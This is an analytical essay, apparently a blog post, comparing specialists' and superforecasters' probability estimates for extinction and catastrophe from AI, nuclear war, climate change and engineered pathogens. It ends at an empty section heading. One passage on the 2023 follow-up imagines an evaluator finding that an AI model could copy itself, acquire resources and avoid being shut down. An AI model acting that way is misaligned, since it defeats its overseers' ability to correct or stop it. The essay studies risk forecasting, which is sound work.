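When experts judged the risk from their own field, AI came first for both catastrophe and extinction. Its lead for catastrophe was modest, at 12% against 8% for nuclear weapons, and the nuclear figure came from only 13 experts.

For extinction, both sets of specialists exceeded the superforecasters by almost the same factor:

$$\frac{3\%}{0.38\%} \approx 7.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.55\%}{0.074\%} \approx 7.4$$

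If specialists inflate the danger of whatever they study, AI experts and nuclear experts seem to do it about equally for extinction, so the inflation cancels. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 5.1 times the risk from nuclear weapons, and the ratio is 5.5 when each field's experts rate their own risk. For catastrophe, AI experts' estimate for AI is 5.6 times the superforecasters' estimate, while nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear weapons is only twice as high. This extra pessimism about AI moves it from second place to first, so the top risk for a billion deaths depends on which group the reader believes, while AI leads for extinction in both comparisons.

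The specialists weren't pessimistic about everything. They and the superforecasters gave almost identical figures for extinction from natural hazards, at about 0.004%, although Karger had thought the specialists might be badly calibrated on all very unlikely events. There are decent historical data on asteroid impacts, and the two groups disagree about risks that lack such data.

Hadshar's post gives AI medians for only superforecasters and AI experts, so it doesn't show directly how generalists or nuclear specialists rated AI. According to Karger, the median across all the experts in the project was a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Only 32 of the 80 experts were AI specialists, so at least eight people from other fields must have been among the 40 or more who gave 6% or higher. Nuclear weapons probably don't account for much of that risk, because every expert group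 had a median below 1% for nuclear extinction. AI is the most likely explanation, although some of these people may have been thinking of engineered pathogens or of something not on the list.

There is better evidence on how AI specialists rated nuclear weapons. The 45 "experts from other fields" in the table must come from AI, biology and climate. Biology and climate had only 21 experts between them, so at least 24 of the 45 were AI specialists. This mostly-AI group gave nuclear catastrophe 8%, the same as the nuclear experts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who work on AI ignore nuclear risk. But their median for nuclear extinction was 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%, about 16 times as high, and that ratio is roughly three times the one among superforecasters. The comparison is rough because the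 AI experts and the group of 45 only partly overlap.

The tournament's nuclear forecasts show no sign that the effective altruism community plays down nuclear war. The generalists, who are the closest match to the people who wrote the rankings, gave the highest median for nuclear extinction of any group. Their 0.7% is seven times Ord's figure, even though his covers a wider range of outcomes. One commenter was surprised that the nuclear experts also went well above Ord, given how many of the experts had ties to effective altruism.

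### People who worry about everything

The Forecasting Research Institute found that risk estimates were highly correlated across topics, so participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from broader disagreement about how fragile the world is.

A field that selects for generally pessimistic people would still rank the risks in the same order if their pessimism raised every estimate by the same factor, but the order could change if it raised the AI estimate more. The estimates could be highly correlated in either case, so we can't tell from the correlation which is true.

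Judging roughly by median extinction estimates, the mostly-AI group was 2.6 times as pessimistic as superforecasters about nuclear weapons, while AI experts were 7.9 times as pessimistic about AI. Whatever makes these people more worried about nuclear war therefore accounts for only part of their extra worry about AI, leaving a factor of about three. That remainder could exist because pessimism affects AI estimates more strongly, because a specific fear of AI led these people into the field, or because they know more about the subject. Removing it would cut AI's lead over nuclear weapons from 16 to 1 to the superforecasters' 5 to 1, and AI would still be first.

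### Were the experts who joined unusual?

A commenter on the tournament's announcement argued that joining was a much stranger choice for experts than for superforecasters, who had presumably already decided that forecasting tournaments were worth their time. Academics who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing to accept the case for extinction from AI. The commenter cited experts' higher dropout rate as a sign that many had second thoughts, and suggested giving participants personality tests and recruiting equally busy academics who work on unrelated subjects.

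This is plausible, but the dropout rate is weak evidence for it, since the experts could have left because they were busier. One participant said a sense of commitment and the money kept them going, and others complained about the workload. If openness decided who stayed, the experts who left should have given lower estimates at the start than those who finished. The organisers could check this because they recorded forecasts from the first stage. Openness also doesn't easily explain why the nuclear experts' extinction estimates exceeded the superforecasters' by nearly as large a factor as the AI experts' did, since worrying about nuclear war is hardly unorthodox.

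Karger thought selection could also have worked in the other direction. The most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather reduce the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them. This didn't worry him much, because the experts' numbers resembled those in earlier studies. But many of those earlier estimates came from the same small community, so they could easily share its biases.

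Superforecasters selected themselves too. Karger said three of them turned him down because they thought these risks weren't real and would rather do crossword puzzles or read. Adding three zeros to the other 88 answers would move the median by only one or two places in the list, which would hardly matter. But a larger number may have felt the same way and not replied.

### Months of argument

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that specialists would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good forecasts, but they mostly didn't converge.

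The arguments about nuclear weapons show how much room there is for judgement even with nearly 80 years of history. Most participants said that the number of nuclear catastrophes so far was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of killing 10% of humanity. Some then used the rule of three, which says that if something hasn't happened in $n$ years, its annual probability is probably below $3/n$. With 77 years of data, that gives a ceiling of about 3.9% per year. At that rate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be

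$$1 - (1 - 0.039)^{78} \approx 95\%$$

so the record on its own rules out very little. Other participants counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, and had to guess how close each one came.

They disagreed most about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, and others doubted that even a global war would. One team noted that most research on the subject seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control. The team couldn't tell whether these researchers started campaigning because their models alarmed them, or were already campaigners when they produced the models. Critics raise the same problem about AI safety, and it applies to the nuclear experts' estimate of 0.55% as well as the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

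Participants argued about how fast AI would advance, whether developers could make it follow human values, and whether people would hand over control of important systems to it. Karger recalled an exchange in which an expert said their forecast came from Toby Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they made no further progress. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how an estimate from one small circle can reappear as an independent expert's view.

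During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times at the start. Karger warned against reading much into the change, because news during those months could also have affected the forecasts.

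The superforecasters' median estimate of AI risk fell slightly. It should have risen if unworried people only needed to hear the case for AI risk from someone who understood it. This counts somewhat against the idea that studying AI risk makes people worry about it, although the debate may have been too poor to test that properly. Participants who commented afterwards described slow replies, hastily written notes and large teams of mostly anonymous usernames.

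Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions that nobody would check for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

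### The 2023 follow-up

In April and May 2023 the same institute brought together 11 AI sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI to find out why people disagreed so strongly about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Open Philanthropy staff and members of the effective altruism community referred the concerned group. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

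The 250-fold gap is weak evidence about experts in general, because the organisers picked people who disagreed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments, but barely changed their views. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer to agreement, but the best one they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

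In one such event, an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a conclusion would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. Asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population, they gave 30% and 40%. Many sceptics apparently thought that AI was dangerous but that the danger would arrive later. A ranking that stops at 2100 records this as a low estimate of AI risk, and a longer time limit could put AI much higher on the sceptics' list. (Nuclear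 war would also have longer to happen.)

### Who was more accurate?

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with the forecasts and found that superforecasters and domain experts had done about equally well overall. But both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had done so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

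| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four questions are far from independent, because the same general advance in language models lies behind all of them. The evidence therefore favours the experts by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four results together.

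For climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Specialists may expect fast change in whatever they study, which happened to be correct for AI but not for hydrogen.

Neither group did especially well. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so it is no reason to favor the extinction forecasts of either the worried or the unworried participants.

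The AI results do suggest that superforecasters were too slow to expect powerful AI, and their forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much this matters. When it told superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. AI experts who answered the same question went from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those above because only some participants replied.)

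So even if the superforecasters accepted that such AI was coming, the experts would still be six times as worried. Most of that disagreement is about what AI would do once it existed, which scores on mathematics tests can't resolve. But correcting the superforecasters' error would probably strengthen AI's position in their ranking. They already ranked it first for extinction, and doubling their 2.13% estimate for an AI catastrophe would also put it slightly above nuclear weapons for catastrophe, if the nuclear figure stayed at 4%.

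The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

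## What do nuclear specialists say when recruited through their own field?

The 2022 tournament included only about a dozen nuclear specialists, and organisations concerned with existential risk had helped to recruit them. A larger survey in 2024 recruited nuclear specialists mainly through their own profession. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, five times the superforecasters' estimate. The survey had no question about extinction, so this figure can't be ranked against estimates of extinction from AI. But it suggests that AI isn't the only field where specialists worry much more than superforecasters do.

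### The 2024 survey

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with Open Nuclear Network, a group that analyses nuclear risks. To find participants, the team advertised through professional bodies such as the European Leadership Network and the Pacific Forum, and searched staff pages and the author lists of reports. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree.

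The team emailed 514 specialists directly, and 239 people registered, including some who had seen the advertisements. To qualify, they needed at least five years' work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 171 who qualified, 110 completed the main survey. The typical expert spent about seven and a half hours on this survey and a second one about policies.

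The question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The public sample came from earlier studies that recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in news and geopolitics, so it doesn't represent the general population.

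People with high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the weakening of arms control. Those with low estimates argued that deterrence has worked since 1945 and that most leaders are rational. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely. The median expert gave a 5% chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people in a year before 2030. If that happened, the median expert would roughly triple their estimate of catastrophe.

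The respondents came from outside the circle that produced the AI rankings, but the survey came from within it. Open Philanthropy funded the survey, and Karger and Tetlock, who worked on it, had also worked on the 2022 tournament. A later article version keeps the medians of 5% and 1%, according to the abstract in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a notice for an October 2025 Harvard seminar.

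### Earlier estimates from nuclear and security experts

Williams and colleagues list several earlier attempts to get numbers from specialists. Apart from the 2022 tournament, these are the main ones, with the 2024 survey added for comparison:

| Survey | Experts | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 | At least one nuclear weapon used in combat | 50 years | 29% (mean) |
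| Lugar, 2005 | 79 | A nuclear attack anywhere | 10 years | 20% (median) |
| PS21, 2015 | 50 | Nuclear war killing more people than the Second World War | 20 years | 5% (median) |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 | More than 10 million deaths | About 21 years | 5% (median) |

Later reports misstate some of these numbers. Williams and colleagues write that Tetlock asked about nuclear war in both 1988 and 1997, and they call the 29% a median. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, the original paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, states that only the 1997 survey included the question, and it gives means. Forecasters answered on a scale marked in steps of ten percentage points, so the median of 11 answers couldn't have been 29%.

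The 2005 figures come from a US senator who had long campaigned against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) asked experts about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. The median estimate for a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%, but the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) uses a higher figure, presumably the mean. A few very high estimates can pull a mean well above the median.

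For the 2015 survey, the think tank Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) polled academics, former senior military officers and political risk specialists. Its press release, PS21 (2015), gives the probability as 6.8%. Williams and colleagues give 5% in their text and 6.8% in a table, and call both medians. The true median appears to be 5%. The mean was about 8.5%, and 6.8% is halfway between the two. The survey question specified 20 years, but the release gives the period as 20 years in one place and 25 in another, and the table in Williams and colleagues has "by 2030", which is 15 years. A probability of 6.8% over 15 years implies a risk per year nearly twice as high as 5% over 20.

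The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) took another approach. It describes three workshops in 2024 that brought together 36 people, including nuclear policy experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. They read about invented crises set in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths, in which the United States faced North Korea, Russia or China. They then estimated the chance of the crisis passing each of a series of thresholds:

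1. 100 more people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary uses one against a US state.

(A sixth threshold lay beyond these.) The organisers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in the answers. Even modest disagreements about single steps can produce very different totals. In a simplified version where a crisis has to pass the thresholds in order, someone who gives each of the five steps a 30% chance gets

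$$0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$$

for a nuclear attack on a US state, while someone who gives each step 50% gets about 3.1%, which is 13 times as high. The real exercise let participants skip thresholds. These probabilities also assume that a crisis has already begun, so turning them into a risk per year would require a separate estimate of how often such crises occur.

### From 10 million deaths to extinction

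The events in these surveys range from a single detonation to a war deadlier than the Second World War. The tournament's nuclear experts gave an 8% chance by 2100 of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 80 times the threshold in the 2024 survey. Even the same people can give very different answers when the threshold changes. PS21's experts gave a 17% chance of a terrorist group or other non-state actor detonating a nuclear device within 20 years, more than three times their median for a war deadlier than the Second World War.

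Suppose someone wants to compare the 2024 experts' 5% with the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. They would need to calculate

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid B)$$

where $A$ is a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2100, $B$ is the death toll passing 10% of humanity, and $C$ is the population falling below 5,000.

The first step is to extend the period from 2045 to 2100. If the yearly risk stays constant, 5% over 21 years becomes

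$$P(A) = 1 - 0.95^{76/21} \approx 17\%$$

over 76 years. But the yearly risk may well change, and many of the experts' reasons concerned present conflicts.

The survey had no question about how large a catastrophe would become, so there is no data for the second step. A war that killed 10 million people in two or three cities could end there, or it could escalate and cause a nuclear winter. Both 10% and 50% seem defensible for $P(B \mid A)$.

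For the third step, the tournament's medians imply that about 7% of catastrophes on that scale would end in extinction according to nuclear experts, and about 2% according to superforecasters. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals believe.)

The lowest of these assumptions give a 0.03% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, and the highest give 0.6%. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from these assumptions, which the 110 experts did not make. Estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, Ord's broader category, would also require estimating the chance that survivors never rebuild.

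Comparing answers across surveys can't fill these gaps either. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave a 1.8% chance of nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050, while those surveyed in 2024 gave only a 1% chance of more than 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045. The five extra years can't explain why the far deadlier event got the higher figure. Either the two groups differed in their views, or superforecasters became less worried between the surveys.

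Nuclear specialists may have had little reason to ask about extinction. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* treats nuclear war as a catastrophic risk but not an existential one. Anyone who shares that view will care more about whether a war is limited or all-out than about whether it kills a billion people or all eight billion.

### Do worried people choose nuclear policy?

People who worry a lot about nuclear war are more likely than most to make a career of preventing it. The Lugar survey gives some reason to suspect this kind of selection. According to an account by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), an American research laboratory, 79% of the survey's respondents thought their country spent too little on nonproliferation, and none thought it spent too much. Those answers may be correct, but they also favour the respondents' own line of work.

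The fivefold gap in 2024 between superforecasters and nuclear experts recruited through their own field was nearly as large as the tournament's gap on AI. In the tournament, specialists' medians for a catastrophe were 5.6 times the superforecasters' for AI but only twice as high for nuclear weapons. A reader who discounts one field's estimate because of this gap should discount the other's by about as much. The comparison is approximate because the surveys used different thresholds and different people.

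Superforecasters aren't the only possible comparison, though. The public sample gave a median twice as high as the experts', so by that standard nuclear specialists look calm. (People without training in probability may give high percentages for any frightening event, as titotal's example of the college graduates suggests.) The 1997 survey also compared experts with other well-informed people, and these were the mean estimates for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat:

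| Group | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| 23 others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The experts gave lower figures for the first 25 years and nearly the same figures after that. If the field mainly attracted alarmists, one would expect their figures to be higher.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected experts to "cry wolf" because they have a career interest in making their subject seem important. They tested this with forecasts of which countries would become declared nuclear powers. When experts gave such an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the experts did so less, so at least some nuclear specialists knew more about their subject without exaggerating it more.

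The study had only four experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers during the period. Skill at predicting who will build a bomb may not carry over to predicting who will use one. In the same study, experts on border disputes and secession predicted those events no better than other people did.

The 2024 survey allows a check on whether specialists exaggerate their own topic. Williams and colleagues asked which conflict would be the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one happened, and compared people who had chosen a conflict as their speciality with everyone else:

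| Conflict | Median probability from its specialists | From other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% |
| China and the USA | 15% | 10% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |

Only the Korean difference was statistically significant. The largest gap is a factor of 1.5, so exaggeration of one's own topic could explain the fivefold gap with superforecasters only if it were much stronger between fields than within this one. But everyone in the table works on nuclear weapons, so this comparison can't show whether the whole field overestimates the risk of nuclear war.

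Selection may skew opinion less in the nuclear field than in AI safety, because the nuclear field also employs people who trust the weapons to keep the peace. Someone who thinks deterrence works can become a strategist or an arms control sceptic, or help to run the arsenal. The mix of views on deterrence in a sample can therefore affect its estimates a good deal. In 1997, people who considered deterrence fragile gave much higher odds of nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.55 for the next ten years and 0.77 for the next hundred. The 2024 experts showed a difference in the same direction, but it could have been chance.

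Recruiting from a different part of the nuclear field could easily give a different median. Most of the 2024 experts came from universities and think tanks, few had worked in government, and very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia. Experts from advocacy organisations tended to give higher estimates and experts linked to government tended to give lower ones, though the groups were too small to rule out chance. If that pattern is real, a survey with more officials and military planners would probably produce a median below 5%.

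Non-response is also a problem. The response rate to direct emails was at most 21%, about the same as in the surveys of AI researchers. Asking for nominations of people who disagree probably widened the range of views, but busy or sceptical people may still not have replied.

The experts' years of experience had no significant relationship with their estimates of catastrophe. If studying the subject steadily made people more worried, the most experienced experts should have given higher estimates. But everyone in the sample had at least two years' experience, so most of any increase in worry could have come before then, and the survey missed people who had left the field.

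### Why many specialists avoid giving odds

Nuclear specialists have been more reluctant than AI safety researchers to publish probabilities. In early 2015, security experts from the United States, Russia and Europe answered a questionnaire for a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works to reduce nuclear risks. *Rising Nuclear Dangers* gave their conclusion in words, stating that the risk of nuclear use was rising but remained low. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy researcher and former Senate staff member, did give odds of nuclear war in a joint post with Rosenberg, but only "despite some epistemic reluctance".

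Forecasts of nuclear risk can be very far apart, mainly because there are so few cases to learn from. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and the Carnegie Endowment doubts that it is relevant today, since Japan didn't know that such weapons existed. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London, and their highest estimate was four million times their lowest.

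A number can also make a guess look like a measurement, and governments may act on it. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in late 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Fear of nuclear war apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. An analyst who expects such a reaction has good reason to hesitate before giving a percentage.

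A specialist who gives odds also risks looking foolish later. Tetlock and colleagues promised their forecasters anonymity to ease fears of professional embarrassment. In the Lugar survey, the median estimate for a nuclear attack within five years was 10%, so the experts thought it much more likely that no attack would happen. Even so, in 2009 the blog Arms Control Wonk suggested that 2010 would have to be a very grim year for the survey's five-year estimates to hold up.

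Avoiding numbers also causes confusion. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In a passage quoted in Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons*, James Acton, a nuclear expert interviewed for the 2024 project, argues that assigning probabilities can help policymakers find out which assumptions they disagree about. The final number doesn't have to be accurate for forecasting to help in this way.

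This reluctance adds another selection effect to rankings of existential risk. Specialists who think nuclear probabilities are meaningless won't contribute to a table of them, however worried they are, and existential risk generalists will often supply the nuclear figure instead. Whether the missing specialists' estimates would raise or lower that figure is unknown.

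## Why are there few comparable numbers from climate and biology specialists?

Climate scientists and biologists make plenty of forecasts, but almost none are about extinction. There appears to be no published survey of climate specialists on how likely warming is to end humanity. The closest equivalent for biology is a question from the 2022 tournament, and only seven specialists answered its final version. So the climate and pandemic figures in the rankings come mostly from generalists, and specialists might give higher or lower ones.

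### What the IPCC estimates

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), hundreds of scientists review climate research in cooperation with the United Nations. They describe their findings with likelihood terms, which express a probability ("likely" means at least 66%), and confidence terms, which express how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. Beard and colleagues recommend this system as a model for existential risk research. But it works badly for very rare events, because the lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change would get the same label as 1 in a billion.

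The IPCC's probabilities also depend on how much greenhouse gas people emit. Its authors work with scenarios that range from rapid cuts to warming of more than 4 °C by 2100. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, explain that the panel chooses not to say how probable each scenario is, which fits a concern that such numbers would understate the real uncertainty. In simplified form, the chance of extinction from climate change is

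$$P(E) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_T P(T \mid s) \times P(E \mid T)$$

where $s$ is an emissions scenario, $T$ is the amount of warming and $E$ is extinction. The IPCC provides the middle term, the chance of each level of warming within a scenario. It deliberately leaves out the first, although it does consider the worst-case scenario implausible. It has no figure for the last.

Beard and colleagues point out that most climate models, including the IPCC's, were built for purposes other than assessing catastrophes. Extreme results therefore appear as outliers, and researchers disagree about whether they indicate a real danger or a fault in the model. Climate scientists such as Xu and Ramanathan have adapted IPCC models to estimate the chance of catastrophic climate change, but someone would still have to estimate how many people would survive it.

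The latest IPCC report describes many serious risks, but extinction is not among them, according to an October 2023 article from MIT's Climate Portal that the blog post *5% chance of AI apocalypse* (2024) reproduces. The article says climate change will "almost certainly not" drive humans extinct or destroy civilisation. This is the nearest thing to a verdict from the profession, but it isn't a probability, and someone who believed Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 could use the same words.

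### What surveys ask climate scientists

Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 IPCC authors, about 23% of those they contacted. The median author expected warming to peak at 2.7 °C by 2100 and saw a 50% chance of it reaching 3 °C. The researchers also asked when the world would reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions and how much carbon dioxide it would be removing in 2050, but they asked nothing about deaths.

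Journalists have run similar surveys. Common Dreams describes one by the Guardian, in which 383 of 843 senior IPCC authors replied and 77% predicted at least 2.5 °C of warming by 2100. One expected "a semi-dystopian future" with great suffering in the Global South, which assumes that people survive. In a survey by the journal Nature, 92 of 233 IPCC authors replied, and according to Gizmodo, most expected "catastrophic" impacts within their lifetimes. That word can describe anything from ruined harvests to mass death, so the answer can't be compared with forecasts that use the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

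More formal elicitations have covered physical thresholds. Scientific American's *How close are we to catastrophic climate change?* describes one in which 14 experts considered a world where the extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases levels off at seven watts per square metre by 2200. Thirteen thought the climate would more likely than not shift to a fundamentally different state, and nine put the chance at 90% or more. To get a figure for an existential risk ranking from this, someone would also need to estimate how likely the world is to trap that much heat, and how likely civilisation would then be to fail in the new climate.

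Bamber and Aspinall asked experts how far melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, then asked some of them again two years later without showing them their first answers. Beard and colleagues cite Bamber and Aspinall's remark that the experts were "exceedingly uncertain". If specialists are this unsure about ice, which they can measure, their estimates of how societies would respond to the flooding would probably vary even more.

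In 2022, eleven scientists asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, calling human extinction and worldwide social collapse "a dangerously underexplored topic" (Borenstein, 2022). Their appeal didn't predict that the worst would happen or estimate the chance of extinction. Luke Kemp, who led the group, argued that temperature rise has "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely but not negligible, and that prudent planning has to consider them (collected in Climate Code Red's *What scientists say about the climate emergency and existential risk*). Kemp also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, the critique of how researchers define existential risk, so the appeal came partly from within that field.

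### What surveys ask biologists

Biosecurity specialists usually estimate the chance of an attack or an outbreak, because governments have to prepare for those. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015) describes a two-round Delphi study in which 59 American experts in fields such as biodefence, public health and counterterrorism estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. They still disagreed widely after seeing one another's anonymous answers, although they thought terrorists and other non-state groups were significantly more likely than governments to use such weapons. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) calls this type of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". Ranking biological attacks among existential risks would also require an estimate of the chance that one kills a large part of humanity.

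Some specialists doubt that terrorists want to cause mass casualties with biological weapons. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the idea that they do as a myth, and criticises policymakers for presenting bioterrorism as an imminent threat without analysing who the attackers would be.

Recent studies have concentrated on whether AI makes an outbreak more likely. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had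 done it by April 2025.

If the yearly risk stayed at 0.3% from 2028 to 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 20%, and at 1.5% it would be about 67%. But the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is about 8,000 times the study's. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* has the same limitation. It models epidemics caused by lone attackers and estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped many more science graduates make and use a virus like influenza.

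The study with 46 experts was also hard to recruit for. According to the forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the organisers invited about 1,500 people, so only 3% finished. They had warned people that the survey might take 5 to 15 hours, which would deter busy biologists whatever they thought of the risk, and might especially deter those who thought the subject was far-fetched.

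### Extinction estimates from seven biologists

The 2022 tournament asked biology specialists about extinction, but kept the questions out of the main round because its funders feared spreading dangerous ideas. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants answered those questions in short surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. (Hadshar mentions only the later survey.) So nobody challenged these forecasts during the months of debate, and readers can't check the reasoning behind them.

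The main round did include a less sensitive question, about a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Together with the survey afterwards, it gives these medians for engineered pathogens by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biology specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% dead | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Over 10% dead | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Extinction (under 5,000 left) | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

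The specialists and superforecasters disagree moderately about whether an engineered pathogen will kill huge numbers of people, and much more about whether it would kill nearly everyone. The specialists' median forecasts imply that about a third of engineered catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' medians imply about 1%.

This is the largest gap between specialists and superforecasters for any risk in the tournament. The specialists' estimate for extinction from all pathogens is 84 times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI and seven for nuclear weapons. Anyone who suspects AI experts of exaggerating the risk they study therefore has even more reason to suspect these biologists.

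The tournament's organizers recruited the biologists in the same way as the other experts. Williams counts fourteen at the start, eight of them graduate students. Only seven answered the final survey, so the median is the fourth-highest answer and could have changed a lot with one or two different respondents. Other researchers have still had to rely on this small group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate yearly pandemic risks, and notes that only 14 biosecurity experts provided them.

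Williams also writes that every type of expert group thought pathogens were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause catastrophe or extinction. The medians don't fully support this. The biology specialists put extinction from pathogens at 1.01%, while the nuclear specialists put extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%. Among the specialists' estimates for their own fields, pathogens rank second for extinction, behind AI at 3%.

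### Would more specialists change the order?

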